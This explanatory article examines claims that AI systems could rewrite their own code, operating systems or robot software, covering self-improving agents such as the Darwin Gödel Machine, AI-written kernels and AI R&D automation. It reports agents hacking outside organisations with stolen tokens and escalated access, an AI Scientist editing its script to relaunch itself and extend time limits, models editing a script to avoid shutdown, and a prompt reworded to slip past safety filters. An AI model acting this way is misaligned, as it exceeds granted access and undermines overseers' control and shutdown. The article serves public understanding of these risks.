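# Could AI systems rewrite their own operating systems or take up robot control software? The claims and what is technically plausible

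## What is claimed, and which software the claims are about

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant depends on several layers of software. The central layer is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text, including program code. Ordinary programs run the model, an operating system shares the computer's processor, memory and devices among those programs, and the devices contain software of their own. Robots have their own layers, from the program that describes a job down to the electronics that drive each motor. Since 2023 scientists, company heads and politicians have warned that AI systems could change such software by themselves. They seldom say which layer they mean, although some layers are much harder to change than others. In 2026 AI agents routinely edit program files, but it is much harder for an agent to replace the core of the operating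 system it runs on or retune the balance of a walking robot.

In the 1960s, according to Scientific American's paraphrase, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself would produce ever smarter versions, each better at making the next, in an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement.

### The claims and their retellings

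The best-known modern version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* on 8 October 2023, Scott Pelley asked him what it would mean for AI systems to be "autonomously writing their own computer code" and then running it (transcript in CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). Hinton called that a serious worry and said that one of the ways such systems "might escape control" was "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves". He gave no date and did not say whether he meant the neural network or the programs around it.

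Within days, BGR's *'Godfather of AI' says that AI could take over* (2023) combined the remark with two of Hinton's other answers, claiming that AI could escape control and take over "in just five years" by rewriting its own code. In the interview, Hinton said that AI might reason better than people within five years. In a separate answer, he called a takeover a possibility and added that he was not saying it would happen. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, stayed closer to the original and wrote that systems might "eventually" modify themselves, but added the phrase "in a sense going rogue", which Hinton did not use.

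Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was misreported more badly. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post on his personal blog, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that existing AI tools would help researchers build better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded in the same sentence that it was not the same as an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code". IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* nonetheless carried a headline in which Altman says AI "Is Already Rewriting Its Own Code", and opened with the claim that AI was doing so "independently". The disclaimer appears further down the article. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) correctly reported that Altman was talking about AI researchers who use AI, and not yet about fully automated self-improvement.

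The claim about robots comes from Logan Graham, of the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangers. In November 2025 he spoke to *Wired* about models "eventually self-embodying", meaning that they might one day operate physical machines. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the experiment that prompted the remark. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, were split at random into two teams and programmed four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, got further and took about half as long. The experiment measured how much a model helps people program a robot, and the self-embodying model was Graham's guess about where that leads. RAND, an American research organisation, has raised the related possibility that a software update could be enough for millions of robots already in circulation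 to embody advanced AI.

By late 2026 the warnings had become more frequent and more urgent, though hardly more precise about software:

- On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), he cautioned that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months.
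- Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a social media post that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.
- At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of systems able to build themselves without human control, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.
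- Hinton planned to put his own warning to European leaders in Dublin. The headline of Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, a Romanian account of a story in *The Telegraph*, has him warning that AI could take control of the world within three years. In the article the three years belong to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who spoke of a high risk over that period. Hinton had been thinking in terms of ten years, and said that Christiano's much shorter estimates alarmed him.

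Hinton's 2023 phrase "modify themselves" suggests an existing system that changes itself. Wang and Burnham were instead talking about building or improving a model, which in the industry now usually means training a successor. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines recursive self-improvement the same way, as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. None of them mentions an operating system. The audience adds that idea when they hear "its own code" and think of the software on their own computers.

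### The layers of a computer that runs a language model

| Layer | What it does | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers, fixed by training, that determine what the model outputs | The developer, by further training; if the developer has published them, anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Inference program | Loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns input text into output text | Engineers at the company that hosts the model |
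| Harness | Passes information to the model, runs the commands in its output and returns the results | The maker of the product, and often its user |
| Operating system | Starts programs, organises files, and gives each user account its rights | The administrator of the machine |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, with full rights over the hardware | The administrator, who can install another version or load extra parts into it |
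| Firmware | Runs a device, such as a disk or a network card, from inside | The device's manufacturer, usually through updates that carry a digital signature |

The weights are the layer least like software in the everyday sense. They are numbers, and a model with 70 billion of them, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. They contain no lines that someone could read and edit to change how the model answers a question. Developers change weights by training, in which a program runs examples through the network and adjusts all the numbers slightly, many times over. *Scientific American* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times, with no data from human games, until it beat its own earlier versions. It certainly improved itself, but it did so by changing its weights, through a procedure that engineers had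 written and left running.

Reporters easily lose this distinction between weights and code. *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (Walsh, 2026) cites reports that AI wrote 80% of "Claude's codebase", which sounds as though Claude wrote most of itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared projects in May 2026. That code can include harnesses and training programs, so it can affect the next model, but it does not include the weights, which nobody writes. Der Spiegel (2026) adds that Anthropic's developers must check the AI's code line by line because too often it does not work.

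### From a line of text to a changed file

A model's weights do not contain an operating system, but the model can imitate one. If asked to behave like a computer terminal, it will print a convincing list of files for a disk that does not exist, because its training text included many such lists. It needs a harness to affect a real disk. An agent is a model combined with a harness that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal.

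Suppose a user asks an agent to change a setting, the port number in a file called settings.txt, to 9090.

1. The harness puts together a block of text that contains the user's request and a description of the tools on offer, one of which runs commands. It sends this text to the inference program.
2. The inference program converts the text into numbers, works through the weights, and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it, and starts again. After a few dozen rounds the output names the command tool and contains the line `echo 'port=9090' > settings.txt`. Nothing on the disk has changed yet. The line is text, just as a poem would be.
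3. The harness scans the output, recognises the format of a tool request and extracts the command. Many harnesses then compare it with a list of permitted commands or show it to the user for approval. If the user refuses, the matter ends here.
4. The harness asks the operating system to start a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. The shell runs under a particular user account and has that account's rights.
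5. The shell asks the kernel to open settings.txt for writing. The kernel compares the account with the permissions on the file. If the account may not write there, the kernel returns an error and the file stays as it was.
6. If it may, the shell hands over the new contents, and the kernel passes them through a driver (the software that translates between the operating system and one kind of device) to the disk. The disk's firmware chooses the memory cells that will hold them.
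7. The harness collects whatever the command printed, adds it to the earlier text and runs the model again. This is the only way in which the result reaches the model.

The kernel cannot distinguish a command written by a model from one written by a person, and it handles both the same way. What the command can change depends on the account that runs it. An agent in an ordinary account can change its user's documents, while the same model issuing the same command from an administrator's account can overwrite the file that holds the kernel. In a chat window with no tools, the command is only displayed as text.

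It can also be unclear which operating system is an agent's "own". Steps 1 and 3 to 7 often happen on the user's laptop, while step 2 happens on servers in a data centre, and the agent normally has permissions on either the laptop or the servers, not both. An agent that wrecked the laptop's operating system would crash its own harness and end its session, but the weights and the inference program would keep serving other users.

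### The layers of a robot

A robot contains one or more computers, so everything above applies to it too. It also has layers of control software, which differ mainly in how fast they have to react.

| Layer | What it does | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Task program | Sets out the job: find the ball, go to it, bring it back | The owner, or the firm that installed the robot |
| Planner | Works out a path or a sequence of movements that avoids obstacles | The installer or the manufacturer |
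| Movement controller | Reads the sensors over and over and sets commands for the joints, so that the robot keeps its balance or its arm stays on course | The manufacturer; on research models, also the laboratory |
| Motor drives | Regulate the current in each motor, thousands of times a second | The manufacturer, through firmware |
| Safety controller | A separate, simple system that limits speed or force, or cuts the power, whatever the main software commands | The manufacturer or a qualified safety engineer, often with a fresh inspection afterwards |

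Many robots link the upper layers with ROS, the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS is a set of programs for passing messages between the parts of a robot's software, and it runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. An AI agent that edits a ROS program is therefore not changing the robot's operating system in the usual sense.

Language models usually work at the top level of a robot's software, largely because they are too slow for the lower levels. A walking robot's movement controller commonly corrects the joints several hundred times a second. At 500 corrections a second, each one has two milliseconds, while a large model can easily need a second or more to write a single line. So the model writes a task program in advance or sends an occasional instruction such as "walk forward", and faster software controls the movement. In its account of a follow-up to the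 robot-dog experiment, Anthropic stated that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level elements of robot control. As a middle route, engineers can give the model a pretrained policy to steer, which is a separate neural network that already turns simple commands or camera images into coordinated movement. Anthropic found that its models performed far better with a robot arm this way than when they controlled the arm directly.

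Calling software a robot's "brain" obscures which software is meant. Briefly's *Robots can program each other's brains with AI* summarises work in which the scientist Peter Burke used generative AI models to program a drone, with software on a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi. On many drones, a computer of that kind handles the mission, while a separate flight controller keeps the aircraft level. Either could be called the brain, but a mistake in the flight controller is much more likely to make the drone crash immediately.

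### Ability, access and initiative

The claim that an AI system "could" rewrite a piece of software can assume up to three things. *Ability* means the system can do the task when given the chance. *Access* means it has the permissions and connections the task requires. *Initiative* means it acts without being told to. A model in a plain chat window may be able to write a working kernel change but have no way to install it. If someone gives it an administrator's account and asks for the change, it has ability and access, but the person took the initiative. If someone asks it to tidy up some old files and it replaces the kernel instead, it shows initiative.

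Most of what AI companies report about self-improvement shows ability and access. Scribner reports that, according to an employee, OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments "as directed by humans". Yang, an expert quoted in *Der Spiegel*, argues that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. He says a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself, which he argues today's models cannot do. Even the system Yang describes would get its first instruction from a person, so initiative is a matter of degree. A system can choose its next step, its sub-tasks or, at most, its goals.

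Incidents in 2026 complicate Yang's picture. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and OpenAI disclosed that its system had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Korea Times explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was asked to perform. People had set these agents a task, and the agents went outside it. They showed limited initiative, but more than a system that only does as directed would show.

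The Hugging Face case also matters for access. In Christiano's account, which Digi24 relays, the agents found users' authentication tokens (digital keys that stand in for a password) and worked their way up to administrator-level access that nobody had granted them. Access therefore depends partly on ability. A system that is good enough at breaking in can obtain permissions its operators never meant it to have, including the administrator permissions needed to change an operating system, so a lack of permission is less reassuring than it may seem. Still, the machines belonged to somebody else, and the account doesn't describe the agents rewriting the software they themselves ran on. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as The Korea Times summarises it, finds early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

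### Where a result was obtained

The setting of a demonstration limits what we can conclude from it. New system software is easiest to try in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and robot software in a simulator, which imitates a physical scene. Both make failure harmless and repetition easy, but they simplify what they imitate. An operating system that starts in an emulator has only had to work with a few well-documented imitation devices, whereas a real laptop has dozens of parts with their own faults and quirks. Similarly, a simulated gripper handles objects whose weight and friction someone has specified in advance.

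Testing on real hardware in a laboratory removes that doubt but leaves others. Project Fetch used real robots, but with the developer's own staff present, and two teams of four people are a very small sample. Changing a product in use is harder still, because the manufacturer may allow only updates that carry its signature, a safety controller may override the main software, and a failed change can injure a bystander or leave the owner with a machine that no longer works. Success in an emulator is good evidence of ability, but it shows little about whether an AI system could get access to a product in a home or factory.

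### One headline taken apart

The headline in IBTimes UK, that AI "Is Already Rewriting Its Own Code", can carry at least four claims.

The claim could mean that AI tools help engineers write the programs used to create the next model. This is the only reading that Altman supports. The software involved is a company's research code, and people give the tools access to it and initiate the work as part of their ordinary daily jobs. Altman's evidence was modest. Scientists had told him they were two or three times more productive than before.

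It could also mean that an agent edits its own harness, the program around the language model. The article gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that researchers instructed to rewrite its own Python code in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) with limited web access. Its improvements still worked when the researchers switched to a different language model, so the agent had improved the harness and not the model's weights. The agent was able to rewrite its own code, but the researchers initiated the work and gave it the access it needed.

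A third reading is that a model changes its own weights as it runs. Many readers probably understand "rewriting its own code" this way, since the weights largely determine how the model behaves. Neither Altman's post nor the article gives an example of this.

The last possibility is that an AI system rewrites the operating system or inference program it runs on, without being asked, while the machine is in use. This would require all three conditions at once, in the most demanding setting, and the article contains no evidence for any part of it. The word "independently" in the article's opening sentence suggests this possibility, although Altman had ruled that word out in the post the article was reporting on.

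## When an AI system changes its own code or weights

For an AI system, "rewriting itself" can mean editing its harness, training new weights, or directly altering its existing weights. Engineers have long done all three to AI systems. As of late 2026, agents edit their own harnesses in experiments, and they do a growing share of the work of training new models under human direction. Direct editing of weights is a specialist technique and plays little part in news about self-improvement.

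### Three kinds of change

Editing the harness changes what the model can see and do but leaves the model itself unchanged. If the harness starts running a program's tests before it accepts the model's work, the same model may complete jobs that it used to fail. The edit is easy to make, since it is only a few lines of code, and anyone who kept the old file can undo it, but finding out whether it helped can take hundreds of test runs. The edit usually takes effect the next time the harness starts, because the computer has already loaded the old version into memory. Some agents avoid this delay. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while the program runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which keeps changing its own tools in the middle of a job.

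Training changes the model itself and can shift its knowledge, its skill at a task and its readiness to refuse a request, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Further training of a small model may take an afternoon on one machine, while training a new model of the most capable kind takes months on many thousands of chips. The training program normally saves the new weights to a new file, and the model answering users keeps its old weights until somebody has the inference program load the new ones. A model that trains new weights this way therefore produces a successor rather than changing itself, even if the product keeps its name. In some small experiments, a model writes its own training examples and an ordinary program trains it on them, but people supply and start that program.

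Direct editing changes chosen weights in the existing file without further training. Engineers do this when they round off all the weights to save memory, and researchers have methods that alter a single fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands. The arithmetic is quick, but knowing which weights to change is much harder, because a fact or habit is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, and a careless edit damages unrelated answers. A program with access to the inference program's memory could make such an edit between one word of output and the next, which is the most literal way for a running model to change. A model on a company's servers normally has no tool that can access that memory. An agent that runs a published model on its own machine could have one, but the self-improving agents that have drawn the most attention modify their harness instead.

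### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea behind the best-known of these agents is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will help. For practical AI systems such proofs are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system works like this:

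1. An archive starts with a single coding agent, a short Python program around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or replaces whole files.
2. A fixed outer program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's odds rise with its test score and fall with the number of children it already has, and no agent's odds ever drop to zero.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature. The outer program hands this proposal back to it as a coding task.
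4. The parent writes the feature into its own Python code. The result is a new agent, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.
5. The outer program tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code at all, it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
6. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive. The outer program discards the others and returns to step 2.

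The researchers ran this loop 80 times on each of two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks): SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source projects, and Polyglot, which uses programming exercises in several languages. They then tested the best agents with other models and on whichever benchmark had not been used to find them.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
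| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The added features were sensible and ordinary, and a good engineer might well have added them. The evolved agents could view part of a file by line number and replace a single phrase in it. They tried a task several times and used a second model call to choose the best attempt. The best evolved agent performed about as well on SWE-bench as the strongest open-source agent designed by hand, but worse than the best commercial ones.

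The weights and benchmarks stayed fixed, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues wrote that such agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left this for later work because of the computing it would need. The scores with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how closely the harness and weights depend on each other. The newer model did no better than the old one in the crude original harness, but it solved three times as many tasks in the evolved harness.

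A second experiment tested more directly whether improvements help an agent make further improvements. The researchers repeated the search but had the original agent do all the editing, so the editor never gained coding skill. Scores rose at first, then levelled off well below those of the full system. This is fair evidence that agents that code better are also better at improving agents, at least over 80 rounds and on this kind of task. In another variant, the researchers dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, so one bad edit held back every version after it. In the full system, the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

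One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents worked in isolated environments with time limits and could not modify the computer that hosted them. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark doesn't measure something important, such as security, the loop could amplify the resulting flaws from one generation to the next.

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024, ran small machine-learning studies from the first idea to a written paper. In one run, it edited its experiment script so that the script kept launching itself. In another, when an experiment ran past the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Nobody had asked for either change, but both involved only the experiment script, and the system's model and operating system stayed the same. Models that "rewrote their code"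 to avoid a shutdown, according to press reports, also edited a small script in the test environment, not their own weights.

### The agents that followed

By August 2026, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) had described 31 representative works on harnesses and self-evolving agents from 2025 and 2026. These works differ mainly in how they choose what to improve and in how much of the improvement process the agent may edit.

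The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which appeared around the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also edits its whole Python program, but it aims for immediate gains in its score and does not deliberately explore weaker versions that might lead to better ones later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps a family tree but picks parents differently. Because a weak agent may have excellent descendants, the system estimates how productive an agent's whole line will be instead of relying on the agent's own score. The name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that perfect knowledge of a line's productivity would, under certain assumptions, be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's original machine, though in practice the system only has an estimate.

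Hyperagents (2026) also makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable, as Gödel Agent had done before it, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This loosens a restriction in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent could improve itself but not its method of improving. Dream-RSI (2026), by contrast, leaves the underlying coding agent alone and replays the history of earlier discoveries to improve its strategy for exploring, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also borrows from biology, with what its subtitle calls "comparative evolution".

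In these systems, an agent can change more of the code that searches for improvements. They are still programs built around a model, though, and improving the code around the model can only make better use of what its weights make possible. Google's AlphaEvolve applies a similar method to other programs, in which a model writes code, automatic tests evaluate it, and the system selects the better versions.

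### How much of AI development AI now does

AI companies produce new weights in their ordinary work, as people and AI systems write training programs, prepare data and run experiments. The companies publish their own measurements of AI's share of this work, and each figure has its own definition.

The most quoted figure is Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Company leaders have publicly given 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that this had come true even at Anthropic. A year later the claim was easier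 to defend. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September 2026.

According to the filing, code volume per engineer had also reached more than 45 times its 2024 level, which does not imply 45 times the progress. When the multiple was eight, Anthropic cautioned that it was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in a July 2026 METR note that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times the code plausibly meant that coding agents had more than doubled an individual researcher's productivity.

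Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to estimate how much AI contributes to the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated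 work carries a risk.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI based its claim on its own measurements. By then, its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every working day of a human employee. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

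### From writing code to rewriting itself

AI can write most of an AI company's code without rewriting itself, because much of that code has little to do with the model. In April 2026, for instance, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the service through which customers' programs reach the model. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but it did not make Claude more capable.

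Some of the code does shape future models. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The company warns that real training would speed up far less, but the exercise is still close to what people mean by AI improving AI. However, any gain goes to a successor, and people chose the goal and the correctness checks in advance, just as Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark.

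The main difference between today's practice and full autonomy is who chooses the goal. As Mint explains the scale, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involved. Anthropic states that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area of research and development that it measured. This statement rests on the company's own records, but Anthropic had some reason to claim more autonomy, because it was preparing to sell shares and presented Claude's role in building its successors as a competitive strength.

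Staff from METR, an outside organization, spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they concluded that people remained in control and that most of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant.

### Is the loop closing?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80% according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July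 and October, or one every month or two. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the trend and saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

An AI system does not need exceptional ideas to change its own code or weights. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that its models do this well. In one project, its agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the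 result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

The first doubts concern the measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR considered a factor between 1.3 and 3 plausible. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on others. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report on the website Bot Mutiny, the factor falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

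Staff surveys provide only limited evidence. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this estimate came from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people are poor at judging how AI affects their own work.

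Faster progress can also have other causes. Before METR's report, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or might have trained an unusually large model. METR's later finding on computing power is evidence against unusually large models as a sustained cause, but Anthropic might still have been catching up. Speeding up one part of a process also tends to move the delay elsewhere. As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University, notes that some observers regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

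The two sides disagree most about research judgement, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Anthropic had its models suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace of development could by default accelerate further.

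## Writing an operating system with AI

Language models can write small operating systems. Since late 2025, hobbyists and engineers have published several written almost entirely by AI agents. A person requested each one, most run only in an emulator, and none could replace Windows or Linux. Developers have also started to use AI on a noticeable share of the changes to Linux, which runs most of the servers that host AI models.

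### What a kernel has to do

A kernel first has to get the machine started. On an ordinary PC, the firmware loads a small program from the disk, and in the traditional scheme the processor begins in a 16-bit mode that dates from 1978. The startup code has to switch it to a 32-bit mode and then to the 64-bit mode that modern software needs. Along the way, it must set up certain tables in memory in the right order. A mistake usually makes the machine restart without an error message.

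Simplicity OS, a hobby project from November 2025, got stuck at this point. *Building a 64-bit OS from Scratch with Claude Code*, a post that Anthropic's coding agent wrote about its own session, describes an hour of crashes while trying to switch to 64-bit mode, after which the model recommended staying with 32 bits. When the user asked it to try again, the model found that its code loaded the 64-bit version of one table while the processor was still executing 32-bit code. The system started once the code used a 32-bit version during setup and the 64-bit version afterwards.

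Once it is running, a kernel has several continuing jobs:

- It manages memory. It keeps a record of which blocks are free and gives each program its own set of addresses, which the processor translates into real locations. This translation is also what stops one program from reading or overwriting another.
- It handles interrupts, the signals with which a clock, keyboard or disk demands attention. The processor drops what it is doing and jumps to a routine in the kernel, which must deal with the event and put everything back as it was.
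- It schedules programs. A clock interrupt arrives many times a second, and the kernel decides each time whether to let the current program continue or to save its state and resume another.
- It talks to devices through drivers, and it gives programs a fixed set of requests, called system calls, for opening files or sending data.

A few thousand lines of code can do all this for one simple machine. A production system needs drivers for thousands of devices, file systems that survive a power cut during a write, defences against hostile programs, and compatibility with decades-old software. It also needs constant repair. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in a single Linux release, and a new release comes out every nine or ten weeks. Some of that work is routine, such as updating drivers when the kernel's internal interfaces change.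 *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (2025) aims to automate this task with language models.

### Four kernels written by AI

The other three projects in the table are VibeOS (Tech Newsday, *Student builds a working operating system with AI*, 2026), vibix (dburkart, *vibix*, 2026) and ntoskrnl-rs (Suiche, *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, 2026). The owner of vibix goes by dburkart. QEMU is a widely used emulator.

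| Project | Model | What the person did | Size | Time | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity OS, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chose the design, pressed on after failures | 10.9 kilobytes | About 6 hours | QEMU |
| VibeOS, January 2026 | Claude, with some use of Gemini Pro | Split the work into small steps | Not reported | A few weeks, 64 sessions | QEMU and a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W |
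| vibix, April to May 2026 | Claude and Cursor agents | Started the agents and approved the scope of large jobs | Not reported | About 5 weeks | QEMU |
| ntoskrnl-rs, core, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Set a one-line goal | About 5,100 lines | 38 minutes of active work | QEMU |
| ntoskrnl-rs, later work | Claude Opus 4.8 | Changed the model, continued the project | About 7,400 lines of new files and 1,290 edits | 8 days | QEMU |

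Matt Suiche's kernel attracted the most attention because of its speed. The post about it is under his name but narrated by an AI agent that calls him "my human", and its figures come from the session's own log, so it is a self-report. The goal was to write a compatible version of ntoskrnl, the central file of Windows, in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors before a program runs. At 13:35 the project directory was empty. The model listed seven tasks in order of dependency, from basic data types through interrupts, memory and scheduling to device access, and worked through them. At 14:10 the kernel started in the emulator and passed 14 tests, and three minutes later the model reported that it had finished. An earlier wording of the goal asked for a "secure" kernel, but Suiche dropped the word when he switched to Fable, whose safety filters often block security work.

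The programmer Maxime Chevalier asked whether 38 minutes left enough time to compile and start a kernel repeatedly, as a person would. Suiche, in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, replied that a start takes about eight seconds and that the model needed very few. The model had already caught two serious faults with quick tests that ran as an ordinary program. One fault involved the strict order of steps after an interrupt. The kernel must signal the interrupt controller that it is done before it switches to another task. If it switches first, the controller keeps waiting for the signal and the machine can freeze.

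The core could not run any program. It had no user mode (the restricted processor mode in which ordinary software runs), and its scheduler existed only to run the kernel's own tests. Opus 4.8 did most of the later work, in 7,491 turns compared with Fable's 197. After eight days of debugging, the kernel could load unmodified Windows drivers and run a few small Microsoft programs, including `sort.exe`. The Windows command prompt started and exited but could not yet execute arbitrary commands. The real Windows kernel has millions of lines of code. The ReactOS project has been publishing an open-source imitation of this kernel since the 1990s, and tutorials on writing small kernels in Rust are easy to find, so the post overstates the task's novelty when it calls it "a problem with no prior solutions to copy". Fable showed a real ability to assemble a well-documented design quickly, which is narrower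 than the ability to invent an operating system.

VibeOS is the only one of the four reported to run on a physical machine, a Raspberry Pi. Kaan Şenol, a student at the Polytechnic University of Turin, had no background in systems programming and said he wrote no code. His system has a graphical desktop, a code editor, Python, a C compiler and the game Doom. Its network connection works only in the emulator, because this model of Raspberry Pi has only a wireless chip, and a driver for that is much harder to write than one for an emulator's network card. VibeOS also has no memory protection, so any program can interfere with the whole system, and modern websites routinely crash it.

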